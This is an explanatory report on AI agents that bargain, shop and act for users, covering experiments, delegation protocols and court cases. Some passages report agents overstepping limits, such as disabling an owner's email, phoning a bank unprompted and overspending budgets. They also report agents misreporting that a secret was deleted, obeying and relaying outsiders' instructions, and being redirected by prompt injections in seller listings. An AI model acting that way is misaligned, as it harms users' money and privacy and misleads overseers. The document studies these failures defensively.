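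A vague excuse may do little to protect someone's privacy. In a simulated exchange from *AgentSocialBench* (2026), agents cutting back a woman's meetings settle on the phrase "temporary personal obligations". The phrase hides her reason, but her colleagues still learn that she has one, so "not available" would often be better.

*CalBench* also scores how fairly agents share the burden of rescheduling. An agent that always gives way will book meetings quickly, but it does so by giving up its own user's errands and evenings. The user sees a tidy calendar, with no record of when the other side could have moved something instead.

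### A sale with two private limits

Suppose a user is selling a lamp and tells their agent to accept no less than $40. The buyer has told another agent to pay no more than $70. At a price *p*, the seller gains *p* − 40 and the buyer gains 70 − *p*, so the two gains always add up to $30. An even split gives a price of $55 and a gain of $15 each.

If the buyer's agent asks for the lowest acceptable price and the seller's agent reveals it, the buyer's agent has no reason to offer much more than $40. The seller may lose up to $15 compared with the even split. If the lamp sells for $42, the seller sees only that the price was above the limit and cannot tell that the buyer would have paid $70.

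| Outcome | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Sale at the even split, $55 | $15 | $15 |
| Seller's agent reveals the minimum; sale at $42 | $2 | $28 |
| Buyer's agent reveals the maximum; sale at $68 | $28 | $2 |
| Seller's agent breaks its limit; sale at $35 | −$5 | $35 |
| No sale | $0 | $0 |

When an agent reveals its user's limit, money moves from that user to the other, but failing to agree loses the whole $30 they could have shared, so a tougher agent isn't always better. If the seller could certainly get $55, a gain of $15, insisting on $60 would raise the gain to $20 but risk losing the sale. Insisting would increase the seller's average gain only if the chance of a sale stayed above 75% (15/20).

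One protection is to keep the $40 minimum out of the text given to the model. The software can store the minimum and block any sale below it, while the model receives only an asking price and so can't reveal the limit. The user should still give the agent a target price, because an agent whose only goal is to stay above $40 could settle for $41.

### Project Deal

Anthropic tested agents on both sides of real sales in December 2025. The company recruited 69 employees in its San Francisco office and gave each of them $100 to trade with. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell, their prices and their preferred style of bargaining. The answers became the instructions for their agents. (One employee asked for an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and got one.)

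The agents then traded in Slack. Software called on them in random order, and each could list an item, make an offer or close a deal. Their users couldn't intervene or approve anything. Anthropic doesn't recommend that arrangement for real use.

The company ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. The employees exchanged goods only for the deals made in one of the all-Opus markets, where agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

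| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals completed per user | About 2 more |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Users' fairness rating, where 4 is balanced | 4.05 against 4.06 |

Each price gap was roughly an eighth of the average price, which was about $20. Gaps in individual cases could be much larger. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while a Haiku agent sold it to the same buyer for $38. Anthropic cautions that the estimates may be too high if Opus agents also chose better opportunities to begin with.

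To see whether people noticed, Anthropic asked participants to rank their results from all four markets without telling them how the markets differed. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus result higher and 11 their Haiku result, a split that could easily arise by chance. Anthropic concludes that the people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice their disadvantage.

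The ranking is weak evidence for that conclusion. The result would have passed the usual 5% significance test only if at least 20 of the 28 had preferred the same model, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate preference. The nearly identical fairness ratings are stronger evidence, and they make sense because a seller who gets $38 for a broken bicycle doesn't normally see the market where it sold for $65.

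Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for more, and the effect was no longer significant once Anthropic accounted for this. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less. Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) found that people's prompts do affect how their agents perform, so the question isn't settled, but a user can't count on stern instructions to make up for a weaker model.

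The participants were volunteers who worked for the company that made the agents, and they were trading with colleagues. Their goodwill may partly explain why 46% said they would pay for such a service. Strangers with more at stake might bargain less politely.

### Budgets and bottom lines

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) simulated larger purchases. They collected real retail prices for 100 products (electronics, vehicles and homes) and had agents haggle over 50 of them. Both agents received the retail price, but only the seller's agent received the wholesale cost and only the buyer's received the budget, which ranged from 20% below wholesale to 20% above retail. Nine models each played both roles, in negotiations of up to 30 rounds.

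The researchers then compared weak models with DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest. When a weak model sold to DeepSeek-R1, the price was on average 9.5% lower than when DeepSeek-R1 was on both sides. When a weak model bought from DeepSeek-R1, the price was about 2% higher. The average payment was about $1.4 million, so expensive homes dominate these percentages, which may not apply to cheaper items such as a used lamp.

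The seller's gain also falls by a larger percentage than the price does. In the lamp sale, a 9.5% drop in price, from $55 to $49.78, cuts the seller's gain from $15 to $9.78, or by about a third.

The seller's model affected the discount more than the buyer's did. When the researchers kept the weakest model, GPT-3.5, as the buyer and changed the seller, the average discount varied by 14.9 percentage points. When they kept GPT-3.5 as the seller and changed the buyer, it varied by 2.6 points. A family that buys a car through an agent may therefore gain less from upgrading its own model than it loses when the dealer upgrades.

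Some agents also exceeded the buyer's budget. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, did so in 11.8% of cases, compared with 2.2% for GPT-4.1 and 0.4% for GPT-4o-mini. No agent overspent when the budget was at or above the retail price, so the risk was greatest for users with tight budgets. A spending cap that the bank or payment software enforces would protect them better than a limit written in the agent's instructions.

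In other cases, buyers' agents paid more than the retail price, often after the seller's agent had asked early on about the buyer's budget. Zhu and colleagues had told the buyers' agents not to reveal the budget unless necessary, but many did. The sellers' agents then moved their offers towards that number, and the buyers' agents accepted. GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini and the DeepSeek models avoided this mistake.

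A generous budget can hurt the buyer even if it stays secret. As budgets rose, agents bargained less and tended to accept the first price they could afford. The average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller at the worst budget level than at the best. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) points out that even without a stated budget, a personal agent can infer from its user's job, purchases and pension contributions that they are well off. It may then suggest an expensive option when the user asked for the cheapest, which is a reason not to give a shopping agent access to payslips.

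These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably handle budgets better. The researchers deliberately kept the prompts simple and used GPT-4o to estimate the wholesale costs and determine when the agents had reached a deal.

### Many sellers and the first offer

If agents can ask hundreds of sellers, their users might expect to find the best one. To test this, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft in which up to 100 customers' agents dealt with 300 businesses' agents. The customers wanted either Mexican food or a contractor. Each asked for one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating, and the researchers scored each purchase as

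U = V × F − P

where V is twice the average price of the items, F is 1 if the business meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't, and P is the price paid. If a meal costs $20 on average, V is $40. A suitable restaurant that charges $18 scores 22, while one that charges the same but lacks the outdoor seating scores −18.

When the search supplied the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible score. With ordinary search, increasing the number of results from three to 100 lowered the total score by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 (which the researchers ran with minimal reasoning) and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, however many they found.

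Agents also strongly favoured whoever answered first. Depending on the model and the market, they accepted the first proposal 60–100% of the time and the third almost never. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of being first at 10 to 30 times. It was smaller for the least biased model, GPT-4.1, which chose the first contractor 4.5 times as often as the third (60% of the time versus 13.3%).

If all the offers are equally good, taking the first one costs the user nothing and saves time. Otherwise, the user may pay more. Suppose three sellers' prices are each equally likely to fall anywhere between $40 and $70. The first offer averages $55 and the lowest of the three averages $47.50, so an agent that waits for all three saves its user $7.50 on average. Sellers who discover that agents don't wait also have more reason to reply quickly than to lower their prices.

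Users can tell an agent to collect at least three offers before accepting one, or to wait until a set time. A marketplace could also release all the offers at once, which would remove the reward for speed.

### Divided loyalty

Developers train language models to help the person they are talking to. In an ordinary chat that person is the user, but when an agent negotiates for its user, it is talking to the other side.

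In a study by Shapira and colleagues, twenty AI researchers used and tested six agents that ran on OpenClaw with either Kimi K2.5 or Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email accounts, shared chat channels and control of their own virtual machines. They carried out most requests from people who weren't their owners, as long as the requests didn't look openly harmful. Several disclosed private information, including the contents of emails. One agent disabled its owner's email setup to protect an outsider's secret and reported that the secret was gone, although the message was still on the mail provider's server.

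The researchers say this happens because these agents have no reliable way to track whom they serve and what they owe to everyone else. By default, they end up "satisfying whoever is speaking most urgently, recently, or coercively". An outsider can make urgent demands while the owner is asleep.

The agents did refuse to forge an email's sender or alter stored messages, and two of them rejected a person who claimed to be their owner. Those two then reassured each other that they had been right. But both had relied on the same chat account that was in doubt, so their agreement gave no further evidence that they were right.

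The study shows that these failures can happen, but not how often. The researchers were looking for weaknesses, gave the agents unusually broad powers and used an early version of OpenClaw with many faults. Most of the outsiders were people, whereas another agent could make the same requests at any hour and in much larger numbers. Problems can also spread between agents. One agent in the study passed an outsider's instructions to another without being asked.

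Divided loyalty needn't involve bad intentions. The lamp buyer's agent might write that its user is a student and ask for the lowest price. A seller might choose to give a student $10 off, but a seller's agent that does so is giving away the seller's money. One participant in Project Deal told his agent that he wanted colleagues to think of him as nice and not as a haggler. Users who feel the same way can set a discount they are willing to give, so the agent doesn't have to guess.

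Watching a few negotiations may not show how an agent behaves when its user is away. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) examines how a user's presence changes an agent's behaviour in negotiations. Records of unattended deals are therefore a better check than a live demonstration.

### When a message becomes an instruction

Prompt injection, in which an agent treats an outsider's text as an instruction, is an extreme form of this problem. The risk is hard to avoid when agents deal with each other because normal messages contain both information and requests, such as "I can pay $50 if you hold the lamp until Friday." The seller's agent has to consider such requests in order to negotiate, but if it followed all of them, it would be working for the buyer.

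A language model receives its user's instructions and the other agent's message as parts of the same text. Shapira and colleagues therefore regard prompt injection as a structural feature of these systems rather than a bug that developers can fix. This means no model can be guaranteed to resist it, although some resist it much better than others.

Bansal and colleagues tested whether agents could be manipulated by adding false credentials, invented popularity, scare stories about competitors and prompt injections to the descriptions of some businesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was barely susceptible to any of them. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted, though Gemini was weaker against the strongest injections in the restaurant market. With GPT-4o and two smaller open models, the injections often redirected every payment to the dishonest business. All these models are at least a year old,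 and the test covered a fixed set of tricks, while real attackers can adapt.

Attackers can also keep trying. An injection that worked 1% of the time (an invented figure) would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. So a developer's figure for how often an agent resists a single attempt can be falsely reassuring if the agent reads messages from strangers all day.

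The best remedy is a design rule that received text never grants permission. Software outside the model has to enforce this rule. Suppose the user has authorised sales at $50 or more, and the agent receives a message that the user has agreed to $45. The agent can pass the claim on, but the software blocks the sale until the user approves it directly, even if the message came from an honest agent.

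This rule protects the agent's authority but doesn't ensure that what the agent reads is true. A seller's agent can still lie about the condition of a car, and the buyer's agent can accept a bad deal within its budget or reveal anything it is allowed to send.

Meta's Rule of Two, which Shapira and colleagues cite, addresses some of the remaining risks. Under this rule, an unsupervised agent should have at most two of three abilities: reading untrusted text, accessing private information, and changing things or communicating with outsiders. An agent that bargains from its user's main account has all three. The user can remove its access to private information by giving it a separate account with no family email or calendar, or can supervise it by approving the final deal.

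### Who gains from an unequal agent

An early OpenClaw user, AJ Stuyvenberg, had his agent buy a car. He told it to look up fair prices on Reddit, contact local dealers, collect quotes and play the dealers off against each other. The agent negotiated with several dealers by email, and Willison lists the purchase among the examples of value that were hard to ignore. The agent could ask for another quote without the fatigue or embarrassment that dealers often use to wear buyers down.

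That is one enthusiast's success story, but companies sell a similar service to people with less technical skill. According to Fortune's *This 30 year old CEO says his AI negotiator can successfully haggle* (2025), CarEdge launched an AI car negotiator in July 2025 and had more than 2,000 paying customers by September. Each agent gets its own email address and phone number, so users can keep theirs private. The chief executive claims that it has saved customers thousands of dollars, but that is hard to assess without knowing what they would have paid on their own.

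People who bargain badly can judge an agent by whether it does better than they would, even if stronger agents exist. In an invented example, a shy seller has a lamp worth $40 to them and would let it go for $44. A weak agent would get $50 and a strong one $58. The weak agent raises the seller's gain from $4 to $10 and saves an evening of messages, though a neighbour with the strong agent would still do better. Someone who would never have got round to selling the lamp gains the full $10.

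This argument is weaker when the stakes are high or the other side upgrades its agent too. A buyer who overpays by 2% loses 80 cents on a $40 lamp but $800 on a $40,000 car. A weak agent is good enough for the lamp, but for the car it makes sense to pay for a better one or at least handle the final round in person.

The inequality could also persist because households are slow to learn which agents get good prices. A dealer who sells hundreds of cars a year can test which agent earns the most, while a family buys one every few years and sees only the price it paid. Zhu and colleagues worry particularly about consumers who run small models on their own devices when large merchants use powerful ones in the cloud. Marketplaces could reduce the gap by showing users what similar items sold for, so that the owner of the folding bicycle, for example, could have seen that $38 was low.

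For small sales, a firm price avoids most of the problem. A seller who asks for $55 and refuses to haggle gets $55 from the buyer with the $70 limit, whichever models the two sides use. However, the seller loses buyers who would have paid between $40 and $55.

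## Proving what was authorised and deciding who answers for it

A person who gets a message from an agent needs to know whether the agent acts for its user and what the user has allowed it to do. The message rarely shows either. If an agent writes "Yes, I'll take it for $50" from the buyer's own account, the seller can't tell whether the buyer typed the words, let the agent send them, or knows nothing about the deal. If the buyer then backs out, the seller also has to work out who owes what.

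### Authenticated delegation

Websites already use a standard called OAuth 2.0 to let one program use someone's account within limits. Before a calendar service can read a person's flight bookings, for example, the airline asks the person to log in and agree. The airline then gives the service a token, a string of data that gives access only to the bookings, so the service never sees the password. An extension, OpenID Connect, lets a company where the person already has an account, such as Google, confirm who they are.

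South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, proposed extending these standards to AI agents, in five steps:

1. The user logs in with an identity provider, which issues a signed token describing the user. This is an ordinary login.
2. The user registers the agent with the same provider. The agent gets its own identity token, with a unique identifier and, if useful, a description of what it can and can't do. The company that supplies the agent could do this in the background.
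3. The user signs a delegation token, which lists what the agent may do and when the permission ends. It refers to both identity tokens, so nobody can attach the permission to another person or another agent.
4. The agent presents the tokens to a shop or to another agent. The shop checks the signatures and the expiry date, and whether the request falls within the permission.
5. If the user withdraws the permission, a shop that looks up the token's status finds that it is no longer valid.

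The signatures use a pair of linked keys. The user's device keeps a private key and uses it to compute a signature from the token's exact text. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if somebody changes even one character, for example by changing $50 to $500.

How soon a withdrawal of permission takes effect depends on how the shop checks that permission. If a token lasts an hour and the shop checks only its expiry time, the agent can keep acting for up to an hour after the user withdraws permission, or for 30 minutes on average if the withdrawal comes at a random moment.

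Writing the limits is the hardest part. South and colleagues recommend listing the resources an agent may use, such as folders, accounts or websites, because ordinary software can enforce the list even when an attacker has tricked the model. A model could translate the user's plain-language instructions into this list for the user to review. South and colleagues acknowledge that the translation may be wrong and that the user may miss the error. Tasks such as "organise the party" also have no obvious list of resources.

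The scheme also poses a privacy risk, because the identity provider takes part in every login and could see that a family's agent deals with a mosque, a clinic and a debt adviser. South and colleagues discuss an alternative in which the user holds signed credentials and shows each service only the part it needs, but fewer websites can accept them.

Later work addresses the risk from combined permissions, such as those behind the keyboard sale. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a system that tracks what an agent has done in a session and rejects forbidden combinations. It also describes credentials that can lose permissions but not gain them when one agent passes a task to another, so the second agent never has more authority than the first.

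### One purchase, from instruction to receipt

Google applied the same idea to shopping in September 2025, when it announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) with the support of more than 60 companies. The protocol relies on mandates, which are signed records of what a user has agreed to. Suppose a user wants a chair so that a grandmother with a bad knee can pray sitting down. Under AP2 as Google first published it, the purchase would go roughly like this:

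1. The user types, "Buy a folding chair for up to $60, to arrive by Thursday." The agent turns this into an intent mandate with the product, the price limit and an expiry date. The user approves it with a fingerprint, and the phone signs it.
2. The agent finds a chair for $48 plus $6 for delivery. The shop draws up a cart with the exact item and the $54 total, and signs it to commit itself to those terms.
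3. If the user is available, she looks at the cart and her phone signs it, which makes it a cart mandate. If she has allowed the agent to buy in her absence, the agent goes ahead only if the cart fits the intent mandate.
4. A payment mandate goes to the card network and the bank. It records that an agent took part and whether the user was present, so the bank can ask for another check if the purchase looks risky.
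5. The bank pays $54, and the shop sends a receipt and the chair.

The user can point to the cart that the shop signed if the shop charges $74, or to the $60 limit if the agent buys a $90 chair. Muse has a simpler arrangement. According to Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site*, it can pay with a single-use card number from the payment service Link. That protects the user's real card but doesn't record what she asked for.

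Suppose the chair arrives on time for $54 but turns out to be a low camping stool that the grandmother can't get up from. Every signature is valid, and the records prove that the user's key signed the words "folding chair" and a price limit. They can't prove that the user read the mandate, realised a camping stool would satisfy it, or wanted this one. As with any approval request, she may have signed without paying attention. If she let the agent buy in her absence, she didn't see the stool before it was bought.

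### Websites that refuse agents

A shop may turn an agent away even if its user has authorised every step. Amazon began to block Meta's AI assistant, Muse, on the evening of 20 September 2026, twelve days after it launched. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, reported the block that night and described it as part of a larger fight over who controls the relationship with the customer. People who had sent Muse to shop there saw a notice that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent" broke the conditions they had accepted as Amazon customers.

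Before blocking Muse, Amazon asked Meta to remove its store from the service, and Meta declined. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) lists Amazon's objections: Meta never told it that Muse would use the store, Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing, and it appears to capture and store customers' login details. Amazon also complained that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages. Its spokesperson compared Muse to a food delivery app, saying such apps should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

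Meta didn't respond to reporters' questions about the block. At launch, it had said that passwords go into secure storage, where Muse can use them without seeing them. That answers the worry about passwords but doesn't explain why Muse browses without identifying itself.

Amazon's terms require an agent to identify itself with a short text in each web request, according to SC Media's *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent from its marketplace*. South and colleagues consider such a text insufficient because any program can write anything there. The requirement also discourages honesty, since a shop that can recognise an agent can block it. A signed delegation token would solve the problem of proof, but shops could still block the agent. Agents will identify themselves reliably only if shops let at least some of them in, as Marks & Spencer and Sainsbury's have agreed to do with Muse in Britain.

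Vogel (2026) reports in *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?* that in October large financial institutions found personal agents working inside customers' online accounts, and that one agent, without authorisation, phoned a bank to file a complaint. The head of JPMorgan Chase said the bank wouldn't admit outside agents it hadn't vetted. David Sacks, a White House adviser, replied that customers had shared their data willingly and that these incidents were not cyberattacks.

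### Amazon v. Perplexity

American courts are considering whether a user's permission is enough to let an agent into a website whose owner refuses it. The dispute is over the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser. On 31 October 2025, Amazon's lawyer sent Perplexity a letter, *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), accusing it of covertly sending its agents into Amazon's store. *Tool or Intruder* (Ropes & Gray, 2026) adds that Perplexity had declined to use an identifying text that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant.

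Amazon sued Perplexity in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. It alleged that Perplexity had disguised Comet's activity as ordinary browsing in Google Chrome. Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a competing product that undermined Amazon's advertising and upselling.

Judge Maxine Chesney sided with Amazon on 9 March 2026. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that she found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered Amazon's systems without authorisation after Amazon told it to stop. In her view, the customers' permission couldn't replace Amazon's. She barred Perplexity's assistant from Amazon and ordered the company to destroy the data it had collected, but the appeals court suspended her order while it considered the case.

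On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals lifted the ban. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains the court's reasoning. The assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The judges therefore concluded that the user had "accessed" Amazon's computers using Perplexity's software as a tool, and that Amazon was unlikely to win under either law. They also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak, including its argument that the assistant might not choose the best price.

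The ruling concerned only a temporary ban, and the judges left open claims based on contract or other civil wrongs. They also noted that the result might differ for an agent that acts more independently or contacts a website directly from its company's servers. That matters for Muse and dots, which run in the cloud. If Muse browses Amazon from Meta's data centre, the connection doesn't go through the user's computer. An OpenClaw agent that shops from a laptop at home looks more like Comet.

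Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but the Ninth Circuit left the decision in place on 10 September. Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with evidence from its own servers. In the latest ruling, on 1 December, a California judge removed some of Amazon's claims but let those about the assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). No court has yet decided whether Perplexity broke the law.

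The August ruling protects the company but leaves its customers more exposed. If the user is the one who enters the store, the user may also be the one who breaks its terms. Amazon's notice to Muse users supports this reading, though Amazon would be much more likely to close a shopper's account than to sue.

### Actual and apparent authority

The law already has rules for deals that one person makes for another. Suppose a woman asks her brother to sell her piano for at least $800. He has actual authority to sell at that price or above, because that is what he reasonably understands her to want. She tells interested buyers only that her brother is handling the sale, and he sells the piano for $600. He has no actual authority to accept that price, but he has apparent authority, because her words led the buyer to reasonably believe that he could agree on a price. The sale binds her, but she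 can seek the missing $200 from her brother.

A personal AI agent can't take the brother's place in law, because legal agency is a relationship between two persons. The agent has to consent to it, owes the principal loyalty, and can be sued by either side. A program can't do any of this, so the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them.

This can leave the user worse off than someone with a human assistant. When a human agent acts with neither actual nor apparent authority, the principal usually isn't bound, and the other party can claim against the agent. A program has no money and can't be sued. A court that took the instrument view literally would treat the program's message as the user's own, even when the program made a mistake. A court might instead borrow from the rules on apparent authority and ask what the other party could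 reasonably have believed. South and colleagues consider it uncertain how courts will adapt these doctrines.

A delegation token would make that question easier to answer. A buyer who can check that an agent may not sell the piano below $800 can't claim to have relied on a deal at $600. To keep the seller's limit private, the check should return only a yes or no, and only for a price the two sides have already reached.

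### Contracts and errors under American law

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 US states have adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Under section 14, an electronic agent can form a contract with a person. Two electronic agents can also form one with each other, even if nobody knew what the agents were doing or looked at the terms.

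The Act dates from 1999, and its drafters had simple, preset programs in mind. In their official comments, they anticipated that programs might one day act autonomously and left the courts to interpret the definition accordingly. A modern agent probably meets the definition, though a user could argue that nobody agrees in advance to whatever a language model might write.

Section 10 covers errors. Suppose a person orders from a shop's automated system and types 10 chairs instead of one. The buyer can undo the order if the system gave no chance, such as a confirmation page, to prevent or correct the mistake. The buyer must also tell the shop about the mistake promptly, return the chairs as instructed, and not have benefited from them. The shop can't remove this right in its terms.

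The right gives the least protection to people who supervise their agents least, because it covers mistakes an individual makes with someone else's program. If the user's own agent orders 10 chairs by mistake, no individual has made the mistake, so the user probably can't rely on the right. The shop may also have shown a confirmation page that only the agent read.

Under another part of section 10, if both sides have agreed on a security procedure and one of them skips it, the other can avoid the effect of an error that the procedure would have caught. South and colleagues suggest that authenticated delegation could serve as such a procedure. A shop that had agreed to check every token, but ignored a $60 limit, would then have trouble enforcing a $90 sale. But the section is about changes and errors in transmission, so a court might not extend it to an agent's bad decision.

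### Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. It told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. This contradicted another page on the airline's site, and Air Canada refused to pay. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument, found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees.

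A private user can't blame a separate software entity either. But Air Canada had chosen the chatbot, put it on its own website and let it explain the airline's own rules. It could have tried thousands of questions on it beforehand and spread the cost of mistakes over millions of tickets. Someone selling a used keyboard has neither the means nor the information to test Muse like that, and buyers don't rely on a stranger's listing as they rely on an airline's fare policy. A court that asks what care was reasonable should expect much less of the private user. (The decision doesn't bind other courts in any case.)

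### A sale, a post and a stranger

An unwanted sale, such as the keyboard deal, probably binds the seller, because the seller connected the account and let the agent write to buyers, and the buyer had no reason to doubt what it wrote. The seller's main way out is the law of mistake, which can release a seller when the buyer should have known something was wrong. A price of $9 for a $900 camera should make a buyer suspicious, but $12 for a $15 keyboard would not. If the seller backs out, the buyer can usually claim only the extra cost of buying the same thing elsewhere, which is often small.

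Unwanted card purchases raise a similar problem. US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50, but use doesn't count as unauthorised if the person using the card had actual, implied or apparent authority. A bank could argue that a customer who gave the agent the card also gave it that authority. Vogel mentions an investor who asked the assistant Instinct to look for available restaurant tables and ended up with a booking and a $200 cancellation fee. He had authorised a search, which looks like a good argument against the fee, but the restaurant knew only that it had received a booking.

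The target of a defamatory post, like the one about Scott Shambaugh, never agreed to anything. In the United States, a private individual who sues for defamation generally has to prove at least negligence. An owner who lets an agent publish accusations about named people without reading them first would struggle to show reasonable care. A federal law, Section 230, usually shields the site that carries the post from liability for what its users publish.

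The provider's liability is less clear. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in 2025, partly because the journalist hadn't believed the claim and OpenAI had warned users about errors. That reasoning may not apply to an agent's public post, because its readers have seen no such warning.

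The Indian Express asks who is legally responsible when an agent hacks into an everyday website. The customer who lost a place on the gym's waiting list has the weakest claim in practice. They would normally have to prove that the user or a company had been careless, and courts in many countries rarely award money for carelessness that causes neither injury nor property damage. A place in a morning class also isn't worth suing over. The gym has a better case because the agent interfered with its system.

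A California law in force since January 2026 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from defending such a case by arguing that the AI acted on its own. They can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm or that someone else caused it. Vogel also reports a proposal by Senators Hawley and Murphy to extend federal anti-hacking law to developers and operators whose agents recklessly cause damage.

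### Who should bear the loss

The case for making users pay for an agent's mistakes is that they choose the agent, instruct it and benefit from it. If somebody else always paid, users would have little reason to write careful limits. They are also the only people who know what they want. But many can't see how the agent works, and one bad mistake could cost a family more than the agent will ever save it.

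Providers can fix a fault once for everybody, and they hold the records that show what happened. They can also insure against losses and include the cost in the price. The objection to holding them liable is that they would charge more, withdraw free versions or ask for approval so often that users stop reading the requests. Volunteers who maintain open-source software such as OpenClaw couldn't pay.

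A platform such as a marketplace can confirm deals, delay risky ones and check delegation tokens, but it may never have agreed to deal with the agent. If it had to cover the losses, its cheapest option would be to block every agent.

An old test for negligence helps to compare these arguments. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand proposed that someone is careless if they fail to take a precaution when

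B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is its size. Suppose an agent makes an unwanted deal in one sale out of 200. A user could prevent 90% of these by answering a two-minute question before each sale, which costs 50 cents if an hour is worth $15. The provider could prevent 60% with a better check that costs 5 cents a sale. (All these figures are invented.)

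| Precaution | Cost per sale | Expected saving if a bad deal costs $30 | Expected saving if a bad deal costs $3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user answers a question | $0.50 | $0.135 | $13.50 |
| The provider improves its check | $0.05 | $0.09 | $9.00 |

The provider's precaution is worth its cost for both cheap and expensive items, but the user's question is worth it only for expensive ones, where it would still save $5.40 a sale after the provider's improvement.

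This supports assigning losses by cause. Providers should pay when an agent exceeds the permission on record or when its design makes a mistake likely, and users should pay for results they clearly asked for. A platform should pay if it agreed to check an agent's authority and didn't. In small sales, the provider should cover most mistakes. The difficult cases are those where a broad permission such as "Allow Always" covers an act the user didn't expect. The provider chose the button's wording and could have made it narrower, which is a good reason to make the provider bear at least part of the loss.

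Any such division depends on evidence, which is often poor. Vogel cites the security firm Manifold's public record of 59 incidents with agents since July 2025. Half of them took 70 days or more to come to light, and security controls detected only 11. Her organisation, EqualAI, also ran a simulated crisis with senior executives, in which the logs didn't contain enough detail to reconstruct what an agent had done. A user who has to prove what went wrong inside a provider's system will usually lose, so the provider should have to produce the log or accept the user's account.

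### Regulators' guidance and providers' terms

Regulators have mostly addressed businesses. In January 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection authority, published a report on agentic AI stating that organisations remain responsible for how the agents they use handle personal data. In March, the Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces British consumer law, told businesses that they answer for their AI agents much as they do for their staff, even if another company supplied the agent. Both publications follow the logic of the Air Canada decision, but they don't settle what a private seller owes a buyer. Advice from Australia's cybersecurity agency does address individuals, but it covers how to avoid harm, not who pays for it.

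The European Union has gone further for physical harm. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. If a defective agent orders food that injures a child with an allergy, the family may be able to claim from the provider without proving that the provider was careless. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as those from a bad sale.

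Providers' terms tend to put those losses on the user. OpenAI's general terms of use from December 2024 limited its liability to $100 or what the customer had paid in the previous twelve months, whichever was higher. A year of ChatGPT Plus costs $240, so the cap would cover a spoiled restaurant booking but not a bad deal on a car. OpenClaw's open-source licence excludes any warranty. Consumer law overrides some of these clauses, particularly in Europe, and the terms can't bind anyone who never accepted them.

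Vogel wants companies to decide, before releasing an assistant, who will investigate its unauthorised actions, who can stop them, and how users will get their money back. Without such a plan, a user may have to sue. CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature* reports that two Comet users sued Perplexity on 27 November 2026 in a proposed class action. They allege that Perplexity kept collecting the addresses of websites they visited after they had switched this off, including while one of them was researching a child custody case. Perplexity didn't immediately respond to a request for comment.
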